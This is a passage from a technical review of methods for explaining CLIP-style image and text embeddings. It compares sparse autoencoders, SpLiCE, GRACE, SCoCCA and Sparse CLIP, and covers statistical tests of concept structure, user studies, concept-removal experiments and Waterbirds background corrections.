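The learned feature fits the photograph best, but its nearest word is "beach", which on its own describes the photograph less well than the fixed list does. The nearest-word rule also names every feature, however poor the match, so a list of names should include each name's similarity to its feature.

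Even a fitting name may not specify exactly what a feature responds to. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature named "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to fur. They trained autoencoders on the patch vectors of three CLIP encoders and took the five images that activated each feature most. They cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared where the feature was active in the area the crops shared. The active locations stayed in place for features that depend on local content but moved for those that depend on the wider image. Removing each group in turn showed that the stable features carried fine spatial detail and the unstable ones carried information about the whole scene.

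Learned directions are also unstable. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi note in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) that small changes in the sparsity, the number of features or the starting weights can produce very different directions with similar reconstruction error. Automatic interpretability scores don't show which set is right, since even random directions can score about as well. Rocchi et al. suggest using directions learned from human labels as a partial reference, and checking whether a few autoencoder features, added with positive weights, can reconstruct them.

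### Why one concept can have two directions

Naming an image feature by its nearest word assumes that image and text embeddings represent the same concept in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They found that most features of autoencoders trained on both kinds of embedding are active for only one kind. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes the same split in two standard types of autoencoder, where an image of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may activate different features. In a variant that chooses features one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, more features were active for both images and texts.

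In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in four models: CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2. They trained one autoencoder on images and another on captions, then paired features whose activations were correlated across matching images and captions. The two features in a pair usually pointed in different directions, even when their correlation was 0.8 or more. In CLIP, an image feature and a caption feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

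Some of this difference may be noise, because two autoencoders trained on the same images could learn different directions. Comparing two such autoencoders would show how much. But the modality gap makes it unlikely that noise explains everything, because an image and its caption would have identical embeddings if they contained the same concepts in the same amounts and every concept had one direction.

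The mismatch would explain why features split. Lee and colleagues proved that, if each concept is rare and the autoencoder has at least two features per concept, reconstruction error is lowest when images and captions get separate features. With fewer features, nearby directions have to share a feature, even if they represent different concepts.

If one feature has to represent both an image direction and a text direction with cosine similarity ρ, the best shared direction lies halfway between them. This direction loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length that the concept contributes to the embedding. For the baseball pair, the loss would be 21%.

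### Getting images and texts to share features

Kaushik and colleagues encouraged sharing during training. For each image and its caption, they added a penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{gs} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

where *z* and *w* are the activations for the image and the caption. Suppose the image activates a feature with strength 3 and the caption activates one with strength 4. If they use the same feature, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If they use different features, it is 3 + 4 = 7. Before applying TopK, the training procedure also hides the same random set of features from both, so that they choose from the same remainder.

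Kaushik and colleagues then measured zero-shot accuracy by comparing an image's activations with those of the class names. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 65.7% with the standard autoencoder to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for CLIP itself. On ImageNet, it rose only from 30.3% to 37.3%, compared with CLIP's 68.6%. They use these scores to measure how well images and texts share features, and don't propose the activations as a replacement for the embeddings.

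Sharing also improved the names. A linear probe was trained on CLIP embeddings to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. With the standard autoencoder, the features that contributed most to the probe had names such as "beautiful blonde", but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the new one, the names included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears". "Golden retriever" appeared in both lists. The words for women and girls match a known flaw of this dataset, in which blonde hair is correlated with gender.

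According to a theorem in the same paper, any split set of features can be turned into one in which every matching pair shares at least one feature. However, the construction adds one feature for every pair in the data, so the theorem doesn't show that a reasonably small set of shared concepts exists.

Dhimoïla and colleagues used a different penalty, which is lower when an image and its caption activate the same features. They kept it weak, and on CLIP's ViT-B/32 the share of variance explained by the reconstruction fell only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.837.

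Lee and colleagues compared both penalties with a method that uses neither. They trained separate autoencoders for images and captions, then used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching, to pair features whose activations correlate. Matching renumbers the features without changing their directions. All methods had the same total number of parameters and used embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/32.

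| Method | Reconstruction error, ImageNet | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | Correct caption ranked first, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.118 | 15.7% | 6.1% |
| With the penalty of Kaushik and colleagues | 0.134 | 26.6% | 7.1% |
| With the penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.118 | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| Separate autoencoders, unmatched | 0.116 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Separate autoencoders, matched | 0.116 | 25.1% | 16.0% |

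Matching afterwards gave much better retrieval and close to the best ImageNet accuracy. Dhimoïla and colleagues ran their retrieval tests on rebuilt embeddings, so the poor result for their penalty doesn't contradict their findings. Their autoencoder may separate shared content from content specific to images or texts without being good at matching an image's features to a caption's.

A user could also avoid the nearest-word rule by naming an image feature after the captions that activate its matched text feature. This doesn't require the two features to have similar directions.

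### Canonical correlation

Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, tackle the mismatch without training a network. They use canonical correlation analysis, a classical method that takes paired data, here images and captions, and finds directions in each set along which the pairs vary together. Let Σ with subscripts *X* and *Y* stand for the covariance matrices of the centred image and caption embeddings, and Σ with subscript *XY* for the covariance between them. The concept directions are the columns of *C*:

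$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2} = Q_x S Q_y^{\top}, \qquad C = \Sigma_X^{1/2} Q_x$$

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which can be computed directly. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each direction with one class name by comparing it with the average embedding of the class's images. For a new image, a Lasso like SpLiCE's finds the weights, except that the weights may be negative.

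Embeddings rebuilt by SCoCCA reached 74% zero-shot accuracy on 500 ImageNet classes with CLIP's ViT-L/14, compared with 48% for SpLiCE and 75% for CLIP. Their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was 0.99, compared with 0.58 for SpLiCE. Setting the weight of an image's own class to zero lowered a classifier's probability for that class by 0.87, compared with 0.20 for SpLiCE.

SCoCCA's explanations are long, however. Its ten largest weights account for 30% of the sum of squared weights, compared with 89% for SpLiCE. Its accuracy was highest when about half its weights were nonzero, which is around 250 concepts per image because it uses 500 directions, one per class. Its near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that these directions mean anything, because 500 directions in a 768-dimensional space could fit well even if they were meaningless. The same is true of SpLiCE's lists of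 512 concepts.

The directions' names depend on labelled images, and one-to-one matching gives every direction a class name even if none fits. The removal test also favours SCoCCA, because its directions are matched to the test's classes, whereas SpLiCE may split a class among several interchangeable words.

### Building sparsity into CLIP's training

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids decomposing the embedding by training new models whose embeddings are already sparse. These are ViT-L/14 models trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs with two changes to the standard recipe. The final layer sets negative coordinates to zero, and the embedding has 55,296 coordinates instead of 768. No extra penalty was needed to make the embeddings sparse. In the better-performing model, about 365 coordinates (0.66%) are active per input on average.

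This model reached 77.1% on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary model trained for comparison. Averaged over six general classification tests, it was slightly ahead (75.6% against 75.1%). It was worse at finding the right MSCOCO image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions mention several subjects.

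Most coordinates respond to both images and texts, so a coordinate can be named without comparing directions. Qin and colleagues passed 98,619 words through the text encoder and recorded which words activated each coordinate most. For one coordinate, the top images showed British currency, buildings and food, and the top words were mostly names of cities. Another responded to both dog roses and rose hips. Some coordinates changed meaning during training, including one that responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, then to David Beckham.

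The method's wider layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and it is unclear whether the good accuracy comes from the extra parameters or the sparsity. Several hundred active coordinates are also too many to read. The results apply only to models trained this way, so they don't show what an existing CLIP model represents.

### GRACE: keeping the words but relaxing the reconstruction

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, keep a fixed vocabulary but no longer require the words to rebuild each embedding exactly. Their method, GRACE, works in four steps:

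1. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and every word in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which a small trained network computes from the image embedding.
3. Turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1, using a softmax, the same calculation that turns CLIP's similarities into probabilities.
4. Add up the word embeddings with these weights, and rotate the sum.

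Step 2 reduces the effect of synonyms, which would otherwise score highly together. Peirone and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into 120 themes and counted how many appeared among the top 25 words for an ImageNet class. The median was 16 with this step and 9 without it.

The rotation in step 4 addresses the modality gap. A weighted average of word embeddings stays in the region of the shared space that texts occupy. GRACE learns one orthogonal matrix *Q*, which turns all the word embeddings together (and may also reflect them) and so can bring this region closer to the images. The angles between words stay the same, so "dog" remains as close to "puppy" as before. If *w* contains the weights and the rows of *C* are the word embeddings, the rebuilt embedding is

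$$\tilde z = w^{\top} C\,Q$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = -\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(\tilde z_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\tilde z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)} + \bigl\lVert \tilde Z\tilde Z^{\top} - ZZ^{\top}\bigr\rVert_F^2$$

where *z* with an index is an image's original embedding and *Z* and *Z̃* hold the original and rebuilt embeddings of a batch, all scaled to length 1. The second term compares similarities between images. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.7, their rebuilt embeddings should too. This term alone would leave the rebuilt embeddings free to rotate together away from the originals, since that wouldn't change their similarities to one another. The first term prevents this by requiring each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to other images in the batch.

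Two further terms shape the weights. One favours using few words, and the other makes the weights similar for images from the same category and different for images from different categories. In the image experiments, the categories were the ImageNet classes, so GRACE's training uses class labels, which SpLiCE doesn't need.

Giving the method more freedom to move the word vectors makes them fit the images better, but makes the weights less meaningful to people. Peirone and colleagues tested the rotation on EgoMCQ, in which a model has to choose which of five video clips fits a text. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of predictions that stay the same when the rebuilt embedding replaces the original. Faithfulness was 67.1% without any rotation, 77.9% with the rotation and 79.9% with an unrestricted matrix. But the correlation between the weights and human judgements of similarity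 fell from 53.9 to 51.0 and 48.3 (on a scale where 100 is perfect).

### How GRACE compares with SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R

The main comparison used CLIP's ViT-B/32 and included EXPLAIN-R, a method that Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues published in 2025. EXPLAIN-R uses a separate captioning model to describe each image, counts which concepts occur in the captions, and learns to turn these counts into a substitute embedding with the same similarities to texts as the original. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE and EXPLAIN-R on ImageNet only. They also tried a version of EXPLAIN-R that takes its concepts from CLIP's own similarities, as GRACE does.

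| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet faithfulness | Flowers102 faithfulness | Food101 faithfulness | Correct caption ranked first, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.92 | – | – | – | 51.90 |
| SpLiCE | 42.91 | 51.33 | 26.12 | 51.80 | 32.26 |
| EXPLAIN-R, from captions | 50.77 | 50.19 | 16.59 | 45.81 | 44.22 |
| EXPLAIN-R, from CLIP similarities | 52.51 | 67.72 | 35.00 | 61.03 | 35.16 |
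| GRACE | 48.04 | 60.15 | 41.78 | 66.83 | 41.80 |

GRACE beat SpLiCE on every measure. Its lead on ImageNet is the least informative, because GRACE was trained with ImageNet's labels. The flower and food datasets are a better test because GRACE wasn't trained on either, and its lead there was about 15 points.

On ImageNet, both versions of EXPLAIN-R were more accurate than GRACE, although Peirone and colleagues write that GRACE outperforms both rivals in classification. The version of EXPLAIN-R based on CLIP's similarities was also more faithful than GRACE. GRACE's advantage is that it transfers better to new subjects.

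Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well an explanation reflects CLIP. The captioning version of EXPLAIN-R was nearly 8 points more accurate than SpLiCE but agreed with CLIP slightly less often. Its concepts come from another model, so it can classify an image correctly for reasons unrelated to CLIP.

All the methods lose a lot of information. GRACE changes CLIP's prediction for about 40% of ImageNet images. On the flower images, GRACE's accuracy was 32.14%, about half of CLIP's 63.39%.

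GRACE's explanations are also harder to read than one might expect from a fixed vocabulary. In the video experiments with 2,139 words, the 50 largest weights added up to only 0.73, so more than a quarter of each explanation was spread over the remaining words. SpLiCE's lists had about 40 entries on two other video datasets.

Some of the words are wrong in ways that a fixed list makes likely. For ImageNet's rickshaws, the strongest word was "tokyo". "Casio g" was among the top words for cassette players, digital clocks and oscilloscopes. The other top words for oscilloscopes were "ultrasound", "heartbeat" and "synthesis". Peirone and colleagues present these as biases of the decomposition that a user can discover. But the oscilloscope words also look like the related words GRACE would use for a glowing trace on a screen if the vocabulary lacked the right one.

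### Human judgements of similar videos

The strongest evidence that GRACE's weights mean something to people comes from ConVisBench, 610 pairs of videos that people rated for similarity in main action, subjects, objects, location and order of actions. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on first-person videos, using Meta's Perception Encoder, a newer CLIP-style model. They then correlated the distance between two videos' weights with the ratings. Averaged over the five aspects, the correlation was 56.3 for GRACE and 50.9 for SpLiCE. SpLiCE was better on objects (62.1 against 58.6), and GRACE's biggest leads were on subjects (60.9 against 47.7) and location (56.3 against 43.7). Training may have helped with location, because the videos' category labels were activities such as cooking or sports, which tend to happen in particular places.

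GRACE's weights also scored higher than the original embeddings, which scored 51.7, but the two scores measure different things. Peirone and colleagues scored the original embeddings by comparing each video with the other video's caption, and the weights by comparing the videos with each other. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the concepts filter out irrelevant noise, which is what they infer from it. When they compared the rebuilt embeddings with captions too, GRACE scored 41.5 and SpLiCE 44.7, both below the original.

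### How much the vocabulary matters

For images, Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE with two vocabularies, one with 18,490 entries from automatic captions of ImageNet pictures and one with 15,000 from LAION's web captions. Switching from the first to the second made little difference to accuracy on ImageNet (48.04% to 47.36%) or food (62.67% to 61.60%), but lowered it from 32.14% to 25.11% on flowers.

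For videos, they varied both the size and the source.

| Video vocabulary | Entries | EgoMCQ accuracy, clips from different videos | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent verbs and nouns from captions | 2,139 | 82.08 | 56.3 |
| The same, reduced to the least redundant words | 343 | – | 51.4 |
| The same, reduced further | 79 | – | 42.1 |
| Caption words merged into broader groups | 700 | 81.35 | 51.0 |
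| Words suggested by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 80.28 | 52.3 |

The vocabulary has little effect on choosing the right clip, but it does affect agreement with people. Reducing the list to 343 words lowered correlation by 4.9 points, almost as much as GRACE's lead over SpLiCE, although Peirone and colleagues conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary. The shorter list from GPT-5.4 did slightly better than the 700 merged groups, which combined words such as "mop", "dust" and "scrub" into "clean". A person comparing two videos would notice the difference between these actions, so merging synonyms can remove useful detail.

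### Why SpLiCE does worse here than in its own paper

SpLiCE lost 19 points of ImageNet accuracy in the GRACE comparison and 27 in the SCoCCA comparison. Bhalla and colleagues reported no loss on ImageNet with 512 concepts, and losses of 0 to 9 points on four other datasets with 20 to 35 concepts.

List length probably accounts for most of the difference. In the original tests too, short lists reduced accuracy more on ImageNet than on the other datasets. Peirone and colleagues don't report how many concepts SpLiCE used per image, but if it used about 40, as it did for videos, the original results would lead us to expect a large loss on ImageNet. The SCoCCA comparison also used short lists, since ten concepts made up most of the weight.

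The models also differ. Bhalla and colleagues used OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which had an ImageNet accuracy of 55.2% in their tests, while the CLIP model in the GRACE comparison scored 61.92% and so had more correct predictions to lose. Gordon and colleagues used the larger ViT-L/14, whose 768-dimensional embeddings are harder to cover than 512-dimensional ones with a word list of the same length.

The vocabulary explains less of the gap between SpLiCE and GRACE. The SpLiCE results in the GRACE paper use LAION words, as in the original SpLiCE paper, and GRACE lost less than one point on ImageNet with the same words. LAION's vocabulary may still suit OpenCLIP better, because OpenCLIP was trained on similar captions.

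SpLiCE's loss in retrieval accuracy depends on how many top-ranked captions are counted. On MSCOCO, the correct caption ranked first for 51.90% of images with CLIP and 32.26% with SpLiCE, a relative drop of 38%. It ranked in the top ten for 90.24% of images with CLIP and 76.44% with SpLiCE, a relative drop of 15%. Bhalla and colleagues also reported a loss of about 15%, but with about 50 concepts and only 1,024 images to search.

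A fair comparison would run every method on the same encoder, keep only the top 10, 20 or 50 concepts from each, and measure faithfulness at each length.

### Which approach to use

SpLiCE with a fixed word list suits someone who has a few images to explain, no training data and a good idea of which words should apply. It is also the best choice if the explanation has to use an agreed set of terms, as in a medical report. The flower results suggest that the list should include the terms of the field.

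GRACE is worth training when there are many images from one field and the user wants weights that can be compared across images, for instance to search for similar ones. It needs images sorted into rough categories, and its weights are less reliable outside the kind of data it was trained on. If a decision depends on the rebuilt embedding matching CLIP's predictions, none of the short-list methods is good enough on ImageNet, so the prediction should come from the original embedding.

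Learned directions are better than a fixed word list for finding things nobody thought to list, such as an artefact in the images. Learning them usually takes hundreds of thousands of embeddings or more. Someone who wants to connect images with captions should train separate autoencoders and match their features. Before relying on a feature, the user should look at the images that activate it most and check whether a second training run finds it again. SCoCCA suits the narrower task of editing embeddings along known classes, and Sparse CLIP is an option only for those who train their own model.

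The two approaches also work together. Peirone and colleagues call the content that words can't express an important subject for future research. An autoencoder trained on the part of each embedding that SpLiCE leaves unexplained would concentrate on this content, and the images that activate its features would show whether the vocabulary needs another word.

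## Testing an explanation and using it to correct the model

TextSpan, SpLiCE and GRACE produce readable words for almost any input, so readability is not evidence that a description is true. Researchers have tested descriptions in three main ways. A statistical test can rule out that the embeddings are shapeless noise. Human ratings measure whether a description sounds right. Removing the described part and measuring what changes comes closest to testing what the model uses, but even when the removal succeeds, the name given to that part may be wrong.

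### Ruling out chance

Random vectors have already served as a baseline for TextSpan's description pool and SpLiCE's vocabulary. Those comparisons test the words. Zhao and colleagues tested the image embeddings themselves, before any words come in. They reasoned that if embeddings contained no concepts, the cloud of embeddings would look the same from every direction. If the embeddings do contain concepts, many images should line up along particular directions, and turning each image at random should destroy the pattern. The test has four steps:

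1. Apply a singular value decomposition to the embeddings. This gives the main directions in which the images differ and a score for each image on each direction. The scores have the same variance on every direction, because otherwise a stretched but featureless cloud would count as structure. The first direction is dropped, since it mostly captures the average.
2. Compute a statistic that is large when images line up along a few directions.
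3. Turn each image's set of scores by its own random rotation, which keeps its length but destroys any direction it shared with other images. Compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of scrambled copies whose statistic is at least as large as the original's.

Zhao and colleagues used two statistics. The first is kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when most images score near zero on a direction while a few score very high. The second is the largest value that the Varimax objective reaches under any rotation *R* of the scores *U*:

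$$V = \max_R \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(UR)_{i\ell}^4-\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(UR)_{i\ell}^2\Bigr)^2\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of images and *k* the number of directions. *V* is large when each image scores high on a few directions and near zero on the others.

Suppose there are two directions, and equal numbers of images lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). On each direction, the mean fourth power and the mean square are both 0.5, so *V* is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. In the scrambled copies, random rotations spread the images evenly around a circle. The mean fourth power falls to 0.375, so *V* is 2 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.25, half the original value, however we turn the axes. If the four original groups lay at 45 degrees to the axes, *V* would be 0 until we turned the axes, which is why we search over all rotations of the axes when computing the statistic.

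For the ImageNet validation images, both statistics were well outside the range of the scrambled copies. For 10,000 images of random pixels passed through CLIP, the p-values were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax. For a matrix of random numbers, they were 0.55 and 0.60.

The controls show that the test doesn't find structure in noise, but real images pass it easily. Any collection that falls into groups will pass, whether the groups are butterflies and screws or photographs from two different cameras. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't handle noise that has its own structure. It also gives one result for the whole collection, so it can't validate a single direction, let alone the word attached to it. The test is most useful at the start of a project with few or unusual images, for checking whether there is any structure to name.

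The rotation that maximises the objective also gives a set of concept directions, and Zhao and colleagues name each one with the best-matching texts from a pool. One rotated direction picked out pictures of butterflies feeding on flowers. The researchers compared it with an unrotated direction, which matched texts about a monarch butterfly, a rain barrel and a room divider. They prove that the rotation recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and sign, if the amounts of the concepts in an image are independent and rarely large. Independence is doubtful for photographs, where sand, sea and swimwear tend to appear together.

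### When a fixed vocabulary must fail

The same paper contains the proof, described earlier, that a vocabulary that misses a true concept causes reconstruction error. The argument is short. Let *A* hold the embeddings, and suppose that it equals *Z*\**C*\*ᵀ, where *C*\* holds the true concepts and *Z*\* their amounts in each image. Any weighted sum of vocabulary vectors stays within the span of the vocabulary *C*_W. Whatever part of the true concepts lies outside that span is lost for every choice of weights *Z*:

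$$\lVert A - Z C_W^{\top}\rVert_F \;\ge\; \lVert Z^{*}(C^{*}-\Pi C^{*})^{\top}\rVert_F \;\ge\; \sigma_k(Z^{*})\,\delta$$

Π is the projection onto the vocabulary's span, δ is the mismatch defined earlier, and σ is the strength of the least prominent combination of concepts.

The bound is almost certainly zero for SpLiCE's large vocabulary, but it matters for short ones. A hospital's list of 200 agreed terms can span at most 200 of an embedding's 512 dimensions, so any finding outside that span is lost, even if an explanation can use every term and negative weights. A user can measure the loss by projecting some embeddings onto the span and training a linear probe on what remains.

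### What ratings by people measure

Bhalla and colleagues compared SpLiCE with two other methods in a user study. A label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM) trains a classifier on an image's scores for concepts that a language model wrote for each class. IP-OMP describes an image with a few concepts from a list made for the task, and allows negative weights. The study used twenty random ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly. For each image, participants saw the six most important concepts from two of the methods and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant the concepts were to the image, how relevant they were to the model's prediction, and how informative they were.

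Participants significantly preferred SpLiCE to both competing methods on relevance to the image and on informativeness, at a threshold of p = 0.01. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim a significant preference on relevance to the prediction, which was the only question about the model.

Even a clear win on that question would have been weak evidence. Participants saw a picture, a class name and some words, so they could judge only whether the words would be good reasons for the class. When the model is right, almost any accurate description of the picture passes. Images the model misclassified would be a better test, because a good description of the picture and a good description of the model's reasons would differ. A stricter study would show people only the words and ask them which class the model chose.

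A list can also account for a prediction exactly and still contain the wrong words. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EZPC, which learns a matrix with one column per concept. Each column starts as the text embedding of a phrase such as "has feathers". For each concept, EZPC scores the image and the class name and multiplies the two scores. These products add up to the class's total score, so the list accounts for EZPC's entire decision.

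Yet for a photograph of the sea, the top concepts included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", though neither was in it. For cardinals, they included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. The arithmetic is exact for EZPC's classifier, but that classifier only approximates CLIP's, and a column may no longer match the meaning of its phrase.

Training balances two aims, keeping the columns near their phrases and reproducing CLIP's predictions. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave the second aim 100 times more weight, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 0.682 to 0.692, almost equal to CLIP's 0.693, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top entries. These figures combine accuracy on classes used in training and on new ones. Similarly, GRACE became more faithful but agreed less with people when its word vectors could move freely. High agreement with CLIP is therefore not evidence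 that the individual words are right.

### Checking words against known facts

Comparing the words with facts about the images is more objective than asking for ratings. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Stanford Cars dataset, which contains cars from 1991 to 2012. They averaged SpLiCE's weights for "convertible" and "yellow" over the cars of each year and compared them with the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars. The trends generally matched, including a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s. This is evidence that the weights for these two words track change over time, but they can't be read as shares because they have no meaningful unit.

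Bhalla and colleagues also used SpLiCE to look for bias in CIFAR-100. In the class "woman", "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. In the class "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed.

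The inspection confirms that SpLiCE found a real pattern in the dataset, but a concept can reach a class's top ten when only about 12% of the pictures clearly show it. The inspection doesn't show whether a classifier trained on these pictures would use swimwear to recognise women. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the classifier's accuracy on women in swimwear and women in other clothes, or remove the concept and measure the effect.

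### What it means to remove a concept

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sufficient and contrastive sets of concepts. A set is sufficient if erasing every other concept leaves the prediction unchanged, and contrastive if erasing the set itself changes the prediction. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient. For others, the prediction changed when they erased "bay" and "countryside" together, but not when they erased either one alone.

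So a concept can support a prediction even if removing it alone changes nothing. The effect of removing a concept also depends on how it is erased, as the photograph of the dog on the beach shows. The photograph's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), with "dog" at (1, 0), "beach" at (0, 1) and "seaside" at (0.6, 0.8). With all three words available, SpLiCE gave "seaside" a weight of 0.625 and "dog" a weight of 0.225.

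| Embedding | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "beach" | Cosine with "seaside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Rebuilt from the list, with "beach" deleted | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Photograph with the "beach" direction removed | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |

Deleting "beach" from the word list does nothing, because "seaside" had already replaced it. Removing the "beach" direction from the embedding erases "beach", but it also weakens "seaside" and strengthens "dog". Canizales and colleagues note that erasure procedures can change the strength of concepts they should leave alone. A convincing removal test therefore has to delete all the words for a concept and show that the model keeps its unrelated abilities.

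### Removing glasses from faces

Bhalla and colleagues ran such a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and checked whether the model could still recognise glasses and gender.

| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP embeddings | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
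| Zero-shot, SpLiCE after the edit | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe on SpLiCE | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Accuracy on glasses fell by 19 points in the zero-shot test and 29 points with the probe, while accuracy on gender fell by 1 and 4 points. The edit mainly affected what its label describes, which is good evidence for these two words. Gender is only one control, though, which is limited support for Bhalla and colleagues' description of the edit as surgical. Hats, age or sunglasses on a forehead would be harder tests because they are closer to glasses.

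The zero-shot result is also less surprising than the probe's. Zero-shot classification compares an image with the text embedding for glasses, and the edit deletes text embeddings for glasses from the image's list, so a drop in the score is expected. The probe learned its own weights from labelled pictures, so its larger fall shows that most of the information about glasses in the list was stored under those two words. These results apply only to the rebuilt embedding. The original embedding contains a part that SpLiCE's list omits, and that part could still reveal the glasses.

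### Removing the background from Waterbirds

The most common test of whether explanations can improve a model is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. It shows birds cut from photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but models tend to rely on the background and mistake a waterbird in a forest for a landbird. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

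Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each head by hand from its TextSpan sentences. Then, without any training, they mean-ablated the direct contributions of every head whose label was about geographic location or the setting of the image. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

| Model | Original | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals |
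|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

People usually cite the gain of 25.2 points for ViT-L-14. A lucky random removal of heads could also gain 10 points, so about 15 points are specific to the labels. For the other two models, the advantage over random heads is only 5 to 6 points. Five random draws are also a small sample, so even if the labels meant nothing, the labelled set would beat all five random sets one time in six. It did so in all three models, which would happen by chance about once in 216 times if the models were independent.

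Worst-group accuracy understates how effective the removal was in ViT-H-14. If the heads carry information about the background, removing them should make the model's accuracy on each type of bird more similar across the two backgrounds. We can check this with the results for the four groups.

| Model and birds | Matching background, before → after | Other background, before → after | Gap, before → after |
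|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, waterbirds | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 22.6 → −1.1 |
| ViT-B-16, landbirds | 96.1 → 94.3 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 50.5 → 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14, waterbirds | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 26.9 → 14.3 |
| ViT-L-14, landbirds | 94.8 → 94.9 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 47.1 → 22.0 |
| ViT-H-14, waterbirds | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 32.6 → 19.0 |
| ViT-H-14, landbirds | 96.4 → 98.0 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 25.4 → 10.1 |

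The gaps shrank in all six rows, and by about the same proportion in ViT-H-14 as in ViT-L-14. The worst-group score of ViT-H-14 stayed low because that model classifies too many birds as landbirds on any background, an error that removing location heads can't fix.

This is good evidence that the labelled heads carry information about the background, but it doesn't establish that "location" is the best name for them. Water and forest also differ in colour and texture, and removing a head that responds to large areas of blue would help in the same way. Removing the same number of colour or texture heads from the same layers would distinguish between these explanations.

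Bhalla and colleagues corrected a linear probe trained on SpLiCE's weights. In the training images, "bamboo" was the strongest concept for landbirds, with an average weight of 0.0196 compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. They removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.97.

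The removed words came from the list itself, so the experiment shows that a person can use the list to spot a probe's reliance on the background and partly correct it. The evidence is weaker than for the attention heads because there was no comparison with removing other words, and the results cover only the two groups with land backgrounds. Removing evidence for "landbird" could have made the probe worse on landbirds over water, a group the results leave out. Most of the original error remains (0.40 of 0.52), either because other words for land stayed in the vocabulary or because the probe makes mistakes unrelated to the background.

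### Two further corrections and a misleading one

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct models, using their rotated directions instead of words from a fixed list. They split embeddings from a ViT-B/32 into 50 directions and looked for those whose best-matching texts shared a background but named different birds. Removing these directions raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%, and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Embeddings rebuilt from all 50 directions had a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, so the gain came from removing directions, not from rebuilding the embeddings.

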